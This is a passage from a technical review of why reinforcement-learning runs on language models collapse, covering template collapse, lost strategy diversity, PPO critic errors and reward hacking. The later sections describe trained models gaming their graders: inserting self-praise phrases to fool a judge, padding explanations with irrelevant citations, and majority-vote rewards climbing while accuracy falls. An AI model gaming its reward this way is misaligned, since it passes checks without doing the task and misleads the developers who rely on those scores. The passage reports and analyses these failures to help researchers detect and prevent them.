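In FrozenLake and Bandit, the spread of rewards fell at least 50 steps before the crash, but in Sokoban it gave no advance warning. A fall in the spread is also ambiguous, since it occurred in FrozenLake while performance was close to optimal. The gradient spikes came too late to serve as a warning, because recovery was unlikely once they began.

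Entropy has no clear place in the sequence. The paper's introduction lists a drop in entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but its results section links collapse to rapid rises or erratic changes in entropy and describes a steady decline as healthy. The repetitive Bandit responses look like an ordinary loss of entropy. The runs with rising entropy might have been template collapse, but checking this would require measuring mutual information.

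Filtering prompts gives better evidence than timing that uniform rewards contribute to the failure. The first *RAGEN* paper trained PPO on only the 75 per cent of FrozenLake prompts with the widest spread of rewards, and training stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100. With only the top 50 per cent, it did not collapse.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* relates the Echo Trap to the rapid collapse that its team fixed by training on one turn from each trajectory instead of several. The model was trained to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions. Trajectories in the training pool averaged 13.4 turns, so splitting a trajectory at every turn yields about 13 samples, and the last few have almost the same prompt. A batch of such samples contains far fewer independent prompts than its size suggests.

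The link to the Echo Trap is the developers' interpretation, and they give no figures for the spread of rewards in the failed runs. The fix also reduced the number of samples per trajectory, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shared text. Keeping every sample but placing those from the same trajectory in different batches would test that effect better.

Shared beginnings would also distort the mutual-information proxy. If two prompts are nearly identical, good reasoning about one will be almost as probable under the other, so retrieval accuracy will fall even in a healthy model. The proxy is easier to interpret on a fixed set of clearly different prompts.

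### Losing access to other strategies

A model can also respond to each question and still have only one way of solving it. That may be harmless if the model has only stopped using methods it doesn't need. Prompting it to use a particular method, such as counting cases instead of using algebra, can test this. If the model still solves the problem that way, training has changed which method it uses by default but has not removed its ability to use the other. The starting model should get the same prompts, because it may never have been able to use some of the methods.

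Huang, Xu and Li (2026) used prompts to probe models that had collapsed late in training (*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*). They conclude that other strategies had become increasingly inaccessible, and that this loss was harmful rather than useful pruning.

Their formal definition of a strategy depends on how responses react to training. Let U_i be the gradient of the log-probability of response i with respect to the model's weights. A small update on response j changes the log-probability of response i by approximately

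(learning rate) × A_j × (U_i · U_j)

where A_j is the advantage of response j. Two responses share a strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both react in nearly the same way to updates on all the rest. On maths problems, responses that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly coupled than responses that used different methods, so the definition does capture something like a method.

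Computing these gradients during training would take too much memory. Huang and colleagues therefore use v_i, the gradient of the log-probability of response i with respect to the model's raw token scores. For a group of G responses, their Mirrored Entanglement Index is

MEI = ‖v_1 + … + v_G‖² / (‖v_1‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²)

For two vectors of length 1, the index is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 if they are at right angles and 4/2 = 2 if they are identical. With G responses, it is about 1 when the responses are unrelated and G when they all push the model in the same direction.

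Huang and colleagues set the alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations from the normal value in two Qwen models before reinforcement learning. For 16 vectors of equal length, this index corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.0009 between pairs. With eight responses instead of 16, the same similarity would give only 1.006, so a team that uses a different group size would have to recalibrate the threshold.

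All five baselines eventually collapsed on AIME 2026: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, and GRPO with a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance from the reference. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early in training, before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues don't report how many steps earlier it crossed, so an engineer would know that something had changed but not how long the run could safely continue.

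The warning sign can also appear without a crash. Huang and colleagues say that on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, concentrating on one strategy need not cause a collapse.

Their theory of why accuracy collapses is less convincing than the observation. They argue that training concentrates each question's probability on one strategy, while a given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies across the test set, so the two must eventually conflict. But the proof counts strategies for different questions separately, so a model with one strategy for each of AIME's 30 problems has 30 strategies. At 43 per cent accuracy, roughly the best the baselines achieved with Qwen3-4B, the bound requires at most 2 × 30^0.43, or about 9, so concentrating on one strategy per question wouldn't violate it.

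The training remedy Mesh Learning provides indirect evidence that the mix of strategies matters. A second model suggests four strategies for each problem, and an added term in the objective stops any one strategy from growing much faster than the others. With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7 per cent on AIME 2026 and training stayed stable. GRPO with the suggested strategies but without the added term reached only 43.3 per cent, so the improvement seems to depend on that term.

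The mutual-information proxy and the Mirrored Entanglement Index were tested by their own developers, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues also calibrated their threshold on two of the models they later used to test it. They estimate that the index adds an almost negligible amount of computation to what the model already does, but this is an estimate rather than a measured time. These experiments don't support either measure well enough to justify stopping a run automatically.

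### Pass@k on fixed prompts

A simpler check is to see whether the model can still solve the same problems when it has many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 16 attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.77.

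Suppose a model solves each problem in half of its attempts. After training, it always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the others. Its single-attempt accuracy has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, but its pass@64 has fallen from almost 100 to 60 per cent. The training reward would show only the improvement. Liu and Chen's GRPO run showed a mild version of this pattern.

Huang and colleagues used up to 128 attempts per problem. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, Mesh Learning beat the baselines by 13.4 points in average accuracy and by 32.6 points at pass@128. The larger gap at pass@128 suggests that the baselines could no longer solve some problems at all, although each AIME problem accounts for 3.3 points.

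Pass@k is easier to set up than either specialised measure because it needs only the existing generator and grader. Whether it also takes less compute depends on the batch size. Sampling 64 attempts at each of 100 problems takes 6,400 responses. Doing this every 50 steps would add less than 2 per cent to the generation in a run like *DAPO*'s, with 8,192 responses per step, but would double it in the *RAGEN-2* runs, with 128 per step. In the *RAGEN-2* runs, the mutual-information proxy would probably take less compute, because it scores text that already exists.

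You can compute the share of prompts with at least one correct response in the group from training rollouts, without extra sampling. But the model has trained on those prompts, and the mix of prompts may change. A fixed held-out set avoids both problems.

Pass@k can miss template collapse when guessing is easy. Random answers to a four-option question give a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90 per cent. An agent that wanders around a small grid may reach the goal in one of 64 attempts without reading the map. Pass@k is much more informative on problems with many possible answers, but it still measures only whether the model can find a correct answer. To tell whether the model used the question, one has to examine its reasoning.

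## When the critic misjudges partial responses

PPO relies on its critic to predict the final reward from a partial response, and wrong predictions can damage a policy even when the grader is accurate and the responses are varied.

### From a prediction to an advantage

Let V_t be the critic's prediction just before token t, based on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The correct value is the average reward that the current policy would earn if it finished the response from that point many times. The temporal-difference error at token t is

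δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

where r_t is the reward for that token and the prediction after the last token counts as zero. Usually only the last token gets a reward. For every earlier token, the error is simply the change in the prediction. If V rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a token, that token has an error of +0.3.

Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, adds up the errors from token t to the end of the response and gives less weight to later ones:

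A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the error at token t counts. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus V_t. According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), λ = 1 leaves the policy's gradient unbiased however inaccurate the critic is, but the estimate has high variance. A lower λ reduces the variance but introduces bias if the critic is wrong.

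The critic predicts V_t before the policy picks token t, so an error in V_t shifts the advantage of every candidate token equally, and its effects cancel over many samples. An error in V_{t+1} can differ between candidates, so its effects do not cancel.

### Low scores for unfinished text

Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both read text and output a number. But a reward model learns to score finished responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that such a critic scores unfinished text too low, with the largest error near the start of the response.

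Take a response of four tokens that is correct half the time, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no sign of the outcome until the end. The right prediction is 0.5 throughout. Suppose the copied critic predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 instead. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are:

| Token | Prediction | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.80 | −0.06 | +0.37 |
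| 2 | 0.2 | +0.74 | −0.17 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.67 | −0.28 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.10 |

An accurate critic would make every average zero. Here, training raises the first token's probability a lot when the response is correct and barely lowers it when the response is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues argue that these inflated advantages make the policy favour early tokens and therefore write shorter responses. However, making early tokens more likely doesn't in itself end a response sooner. A more direct cause may be how GAE calculates advantages. Suppose the policy can end its response now or continue for hundreds of tokens, with a 50 per cent chance of success either way. If it ends now, the advantage includes the full reward, which averages 0.5. If it continues, the advantage depends mostly on the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, which might average 0.2.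 The advantage of ending now is therefore 0.3 higher on average. At λ = 1 this difference would disappear, because both advantages would include the full reward.

### A reward that fades on the way back

A low λ can also prevent training from correcting the critic's errors. The trainer fits V_t to a target, usually A_t + V_t, with both terms computed before the update. At λ = 1, the target is the final reward. At lower values, the reward's weight in the target shrinks by a factor of λ for each token between the prediction and the reward.

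This hardly matters in the four-token response, where the reward still has a weight of 0.95³ = 0.86 at the first token. In a longer response, the weight a hundred tokens before the end is only 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. If the critic predicts 0.1 throughout such responses when the true value is 0.5, its target at that point is 0.105 if the response is correct and 0.099 if it is wrong, an average of 0.102. With λ = 1, the targets would be 1 and 0, which average to the correct 0.5.

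Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, has a remedy for each problem. They first train the critic on responses from a frozen policy, a step they call value pretraining. They then use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages.

GAE can subtract any critic's V_t without biasing the policy's gradient. But when λ is below 1, the estimate also contains the critic's later predictions, and errors in those do bias the gradient. Their claim that any critic can supply those advantages without bias is therefore wrong when λ is below 1.

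### The VC-PPO and VAPO experiments

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths, using PPO with λ = 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model. Response length and the score on AIME problems both fell as soon as training began. The verifier checked only the final answer, so a length penalty did not cause the drop. Advantages were most inflated for the earliest tokens, as in the example. With value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

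The paper reports that VC-PPO raised the AIME score from 5.6, in runs with a context of 8,000 tokens, to 49.0, in a run with 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 41.9, compared with 35.8 for GRPO.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept value pretraining and the separate values of λ, and added five other changes. The table gives AIME accuracy in per cent for both methods.

| Version | VC-PPO, 8,000 tokens | VAPO |
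|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate values of λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | not applicable | 45 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |

VAPO's results are strong evidence for value pretraining. Without it, the model collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO, answering directly with no reasoning. Three runs of the full method peaked at 60 to 61, so chance is unlikely to explain the 49-point drop without pretraining. More pretraining isn't always better, though. In a VC-PPO comparison after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150.

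The evidence on reward decay is weaker. VC-PPO scores 29.4 without separate values of λ, the same as with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, and two of the other three benchmark scores also match. If these are the same run, the ablation shows how much noisy advantages hurt the policy and doesn't test decay in the critic's targets. VAPO's score of 33 is more relevant because Yue and colleagues attribute that drop to decay.

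VAPO's main change to GAE is to make the policy's λ depend on the response length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × L)

This gives 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The advantage at each token then draws mainly on the next 5 per cent of the response, whatever its length. At the first token, the final error has a weight of only about e^(−20), so the advantage there depends almost entirely on the critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses 0.4 instead of 0.05, which raises that weight to about 8 per cent.

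### Agents and unfinished episodes

A badly initialised critic can also ruin agent training. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps, with rewards between 0 and 1. A randomly initialised critic made predictions outside that range, and the policy collapsed immediately. Training the critic alone for the first 30 steps prevented the collapse. Initialising the critic to predict 0.1 for everything also prevented it, and let the policy learn sooner. Even if a constant prediction is wrong, it creates no false differences between one token and the next.

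Episodes that stop early are another source of error. When a system fault cuts an episode short, the usual GAE approach is to estimate the missing future reward with the critic's prediction. *Darwin Mobile Agent* got faster learning and higher final success by setting it to zero instead.

Many systems drop responses that reach the length limit, because their rewards are noisy. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, dropped these truncated responses from both the policy's and the critic's updates when training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on programming problems. The reward among finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100 per cent and the overall reward stayed low.

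Suppose half the responses finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the rest earn 0. The correct prediction for the prompt is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict 0.8. A typical finished response then gets an advantage of 0 instead of +0.4, so training doesn't reinforce finishing.

Of the three filtering schemes Zhou and colleagues tried, using truncated responses to train only the critic worked best, although truncation still spiked and reward dropped near step 160. They attribute some of the remaining instability to prompts with widely varying rewards, which produce larger critic gradients. Their full method gives those prompts less weight and uses smaller batches for the critic. It stayed stable on programming, maths and multi-turn search, and its best search score was 9.5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than ordinary PPO's. They ran each method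 once per task.

Long agent episodes also make reward decay worse, because a trajectory may contain thousands of tokens but only a few actions. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies λ once per turn instead of once per token. With λ = 0.8 and eight turns, about the average in one of the paper's search runs, the final error has a weight of 0.8^7 = 0.21 in the first turn's advantage. A second calculation distributes credit among the tokens within each turn.

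Replacing only PPO's advantages with these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus from 40.9 to 45.7. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of one run. Ren and colleagues chose the turn as their unit partly because differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variance in the critic's predictions within a trajectory. But the true chance of success may change much more within a turn than those predictions do.

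### Predictions that stay flat

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this kind of insensitivity in maths training. At 19 points in each of 64 responses, they had the policy finish the response at least 128 times and recorded how often it succeeded. The success rate often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions barely changed, a pattern they call value flattening.

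*TPPO* (2026) gives an example in which the estimated chance of success fell by 0.99 when the model wrote the false statement "The only solution is x=0". The paper also tested whether PPO critics can at least predict the direction of such changes, and found that further training did not reliably improve their accuracy.

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to λ = 1, the setting that VC-PPO recommends for the critic. Every token in a response then has the same target, the final reward R. The average squared error over the response is

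(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response

so for any single response, flat predictions reduce the loss. Over many responses, the best prediction is still the true value, because bad steps are followed by more failures. Flattening must therefore also reflect limited data or imperfect training.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues train the critic on only three or four widely spaced positions per response. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. With three randomly placed positions, the smaller model reached only 36.6 per cent. Random positions also reduce the number of predictions that the variance term covers, so this result suggests that spacing matters more than that term. The other cause that Li and colleagues propose is that neighbouring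 tokens share nearly all their context and produce similar gradients.

### Checking the critic

The most common summary of a critic's accuracy is

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)

where the return is the reward that the response went on to earn. A value of 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in returns, 0 means they do no better than a constant, and a negative value means they do worse. Explained variance should therefore rise as the critic improves. The VC-PPO and VAPO papers both recommend pretraining until the value loss and explained variance reach "sufficiently low values", which is right for the loss but the wrong way round for explained variance.

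*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, used explained variance to set learning rates. Increasing the critic's rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11. At −39, the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the returns.

A high explained variance can be misleading. If the software computes it against targets with λ below 1, it is partly comparing the critic with its own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues saw explained variance approach 1 in a run that remained unstable. Even against true returns, a critic can score well by recognising which prompts are easy. If half the prompts have a 90 per cent success rate and the rest 10 per cent, a critic that predicts those rates and ignores the response has an explained variance of 0.64.

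The measure can also miss the bias that Yuan and colleagues found. It ignores any constant error, and in the four-token example its value is −0.05, which few engineers would distinguish from the 0 of a perfect critic.

Averaging the return minus the prediction at each token position shows the bias. In the example, the averages are +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, and for an accurate critic they would all be close to zero. PPO already computes the returns and predictions, so the check takes almost no extra compute. Positions should be counted from the start of the response, not as a fraction of its final length, because the critic didn't know the final length when it made the prediction.

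A similar check is to group the predictions by size and compare each group with its outcomes. Responses with a prediction near 0.8 should succeed about 80 per cent of the time. This tests the critic's calibration, but flat predictions can pass it.

Sampling repeated completions from the same partial response can detect flattening. Li and colleagues sampled at least 155,000 completions, equivalent to 19 training steps at *DAPO*'s batch size. A rougher check could sample 32 completions from each of five positions in 20 responses, for a total of 3,200. Each estimate could be off by about 0.17 in either direction, but that is accurate enough to show that the critic is wrong if it predicts 0.1 where the true value is 0.5.

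*Privy to the Foil* (2026) used repeated completions to compare critics at different positions in a response. An ordinary PPO critic's squared error generally grew along the response, reaching about 0.15 at the last position tested, compared with 0.05 for the paper's modified critic. Yuan and colleagues found the largest errors at the start, but they tested a copy of a reward model before training it as a critic. In a trained critic, flat predictions may do little harm early in the response, when most outcomes are still uncertain, and become less accurate as the true chance of success moves towards 0 or 1.

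### Critic failure or policy failure

A badly initialised critic is biased before the first policy update. To check for this, an engineer can generate a batch from the starting model and plot the return minus the critic's prediction at each token position. If the average is far from zero at early tokens while the held-out score is still normal, the critic is the likely cause of any collapse that follows. In a policy failure, the critic may look accurate at first, and large importance ratios or malformed responses appear before its errors grow. The order of these signs matters because the critic's predictions will probably be wrong late in a crash whatever the cause, since a damaged policy writes text unlike anything the critic has trained on.

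Changing one part at a time gives stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have earned nearly full reward. Under standard PPO with λ = 1, the reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when they replaced PPO's clip, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, with a clip that limits the difference between the two. This points to a policy failure, since they had not changed the critic's training method.

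Lowering λ to 0.99 gave the critic's later predictions more influence on the policy, and training became unstable again. Restricting those predictions to the range of possible rewards, 0 to 1, restored stability. The second instability, in the same model and on the same problems as the first, was therefore a critic failure.

An engineer can also repeat the run with GRPO, which has no critic. If the reward crashes again, a critic failure can't have caused the new crash. If it doesn't, a critic failure becomes a more likely cause of the original crash, but switching to GRPO changes the advantages in other ways too.

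GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, can also distort policy updates. With four responses and a 50 per cent success rate, chance alone gives that average a standard deviation of 0.25. The baseline can also reproduce the truncation problem that Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose two of the four responses reach the length limit and the other two are correct. If the software drops the truncated pair before computing the average, both finished responses get an advantage of zero, and the update again does not reinforce finishing.

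## When the reward stops measuring the goal

In a proxy failure, the reward function gives high scores for something the developers did not want, even though the critic can be accurate, the updates moderate and the responses varied. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely regardless of why they scored well, so measured reward usually climbs while the held-out score falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

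### How an exploit spreads

An exploit is a way to earn reward without doing the task, and it often spreads through prompts that the model can't solve. Suppose 5 per cent of responses contain a phrase that fools the grader on any prompt. On a prompt that the model never solves, a group of 16 responses has a 56 per cent chance of including at least one with the phrase (1 − 0.95^16). If exactly one has it, GRPO gives that response an advantage of √15, or about +3.9, and makes the other 15 less likely. The updates from different prompts reinforce one another because the same phrase works on all of them, whereas a correct solution to one problem may not help with the next.

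The damage becomes a visible crash in one of three ways. First, developers may introduce a stricter grader. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, so switching to an accurate verifier at the end of such a run would cut the logged reward at once, with no change in the model. Second, the exploit may ruin the model's ordinary output, as repetition did in the *Stop Summation* run. Third, the plotted curve may be the held-out score, which shows the decline as it happens.

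### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against a learned reward model before quality declines. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its score served as the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then used PPO to train policies against those. The gold reward rose and then fell, following

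gold reward = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL between the current policy and the starting one, a and b are constants, and the starting policy scores zero. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak comes at log d = a/b − 1, where the gold reward is b × d.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, where log d = 1.5, d = 4.48 and the KL is 20. It falls to 0.79 at a KL of 100 and returns to zero at 148. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of 106 and raises it to 3.09. Larger reward models changed the curve in this direction, because b fell as they grew while a stayed roughly constant.

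Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may have learned to reward length and keep doing so after it has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline, because it would only make gold reward rise more slowly than measured reward. If measured reward equals gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of measured reward brings half a point of gold reward on average.

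In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the trade-off, though they warn this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than picking the best of several samples, so the KL at which one method peaks is not a safe limit for another.

The formula breaks down near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. This affects a remedy that Gao and colleagues analyse, retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times during training. The formula predicts a gain of b × d × log k, which would grow without limit as the rounds became shorter. They accept that the prediction must fail beyond some number of rounds.

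*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

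### Programs and judges as graders

This decline need not occur when the reward comes from a sound program. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares a learned verifier with one that runs the code, using each to pick the best of N programs. With the execution verifier, the gold score kept rising and reached 0.831 at N = 2,048. With the learned verifier, the gold score peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104, while the verifier's score rose throughout. No policy was trained, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection from any damage done by policy updates.

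Many programs used as verifiers check only part of the goal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the true score of every response. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. A program works out which features decided the outcome, and the true score rewards citing those and no others. The model's true score began at 0.731, and the table shows its true score after 150 training steps with different verifiers.

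| Verifier used in training | Final measured reward | Final true score | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Are the cited features enough to fix the decision? | 1.000 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Are the deciding features among those cited? | 1.000 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Is the decision itself right? | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |
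| Exact, but with one policy rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 | 5.0 to 3.3 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors in reading citations | 0.515 | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 |

(Measured reward comes from training batches and the true score from 96 held-out cases, so the two differ even for the exact verifier.)

Training with each of four verifiers ended at a perfect measured reward, but the model improved under one and got worse under the other three. With the two checks that ignored irrelevant citations, the model learned to pad its responses with them. One late response cited eight features when three decided the outcome. The word count did not rise, so a chart of response length would not have shown the padding.

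The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations about 0.3 too low but still ranked them almost correctly, and the model improved. GRPO compares responses within a group, so scoring every response too low by the same amount does no harm. Random errors lowered both the measured and the true score, unlike in the usual proxy failure.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the first padding experiment in ten further runs with different models and software. The measured damage was above zero in all ten runs and larger than two standard errors in seven. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original set-up. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

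A better judge also helps where no program can grade the response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using one of two judges for the reward, and re-graded the results with a panel of other models. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76 to 82 per cent of its gradings. When it was used for training, its reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, and the model trained with it kept improving to the last checkpoint. But throughout training, the panel rejected some of the criteria that this stronger judge had newly marked as met.

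### Judges that reward self-praise

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports an exploit that appeared while a laboratory was training its own models. A language-model judge scored each predicted environment response from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

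The developers made three changes. They added a program that marks some predictions right or wrong. They instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so that self-praise earned nothing in those cases. They also gave the judge only the extracted prediction, without the model's reasoning. The judge's score has nine times the weight of the program's, so persuasive text could still affect most of the reward. The report gives no figures for how common the self-praise was or how much each change reduced it.

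### Rewards that a model generates itself

Some methods train without known correct answers. Majority voting treats the most common answer in a group of responses as correct and rewards the responses that match it. This works when the model is usually right, but otherwise the reward can reach its maximum while accuracy falls to zero.

Suppose 60 per cent of responses to the divisor question say 20 and 40 per cent say 24, the correct answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that with a KL penalty of weight β, one complete step to the best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, and the KL measured afresh from each new policy, three such steps have this effect:

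| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward (share saying 20) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy (share saying 24) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority voting as the reward. Early on, this matched or beat training with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They also varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps.

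Dataset size mattered more. Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model hacked the reward. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held for all three random seeds. The policy trained on 32 problems also moved about half as far from the reference as the one trained on 512.

The divisor example can't explain this. The proof by He and colleagues treats each problem separately and assumes that its majority answer never changes. If so, accuracy would settle at the share of problems whose first majority answer was right. But when the researchers trained seven models until collapse, the share of rewards that agreed with the correct grading fell below 1 per cent for every model. On many problems, the majority answer must have changed from right to wrong.

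*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the weights that all the problems share. In a simple case, each problem has two possible answers and some weights of its own, and one shared weight pushes every problem towards the same answer. With N problems, each problem's own weights get only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared weight gets signal from all of them. Each problem therefore takes longer to settle individually as N grows, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow and overturn the minority.

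For groups of three responses, Ding's simulations put the start of collapse at roughly

N × λ² × ln(0.096 / F) = 2.6, with F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where λ is the strength of the shared weight and p is the probability of each problem's preferred answer at the start. If λ is 0.1 and p is 0.62, collapse begins at about 500 problems. If p is 0.70, it begins at about 1,900, and if p is above 0.79 it never begins. The value of λ here is only an illustration, so the resemblance to He and colleagues' threshold isn't evidence for the theory.

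The better evidence comes from a small Transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back. However, forecasts based on the network's initial state were right no more often than a forecast that every run would collapse. Ding also added a bonus for using different answers across problems. This stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but the model collapsed in another way and still lost accuracy. A healthy spread of answers therefore doesn't prove that majority voting is working.

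Rewards for confidence fail in a similar way. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy or high certainty, and most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their starting point. The early gain came mainly from following instructions better, with little improvement in reasoning. Some runs ended with huge gradients and a sudden drop in response length, which an engineer could easily mistake for a policy failure. One maths-trained model, however, kept improving throughout.

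One remedy is to take the answer key from somewhere other than the responses being graded. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried two sources, the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question and the majority answer of a slowly updated copy of the model. Both made training more stable, but their effects on accuracy were mixed. For Qwen3-8B-Base, rephrasing raised the score on MATH-500 from 79.8 per cent with plain majority voting to 81.2, but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 15.1. Rephrasing also would not catch a misconception that produces the same wrong majority answer on both versions of a question.

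He and colleagues tested whether a model can grade itself better when answers are easier to check than to find. They used a task of this kind, combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Around step 200, reward accuracy dipped as the policy began to exploit the check, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5. Task accuracy rose throughout, so a temporary fall in reward accuracy does not always lead to a crash.

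### Length penalties

Developers often reward short answers to save computation, and the reward then measures brevity as well as correctness. Lee and colleagues compared several such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. They classed eight runs as applying a continuous length penalty to wrong answers, and all eight collapsed. One of the six runs without this penalty also collapsed.

In the cleanest comparison, the bonus for short correct answers stays at up to 0.3, and only the weight of the length term on wrong answers changes. The table shows results on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 88.8 per cent and averaged 5,553 tokens.

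| Weight on wrong answers | Accuracy at step 600 (%) | Accuracy at step 1,200 (%) | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.0 | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 80.6 | 59.6 | 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0 | 65.8 | 901 |
| 0.05 | 83.8 | 61.8 | 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. The division then cancels the weight on length, so 0.01 produces the same advantages as 0.10, which explains why a tiny weight can matter. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, so Lee and colleagues are mistaken in also arguing that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge.

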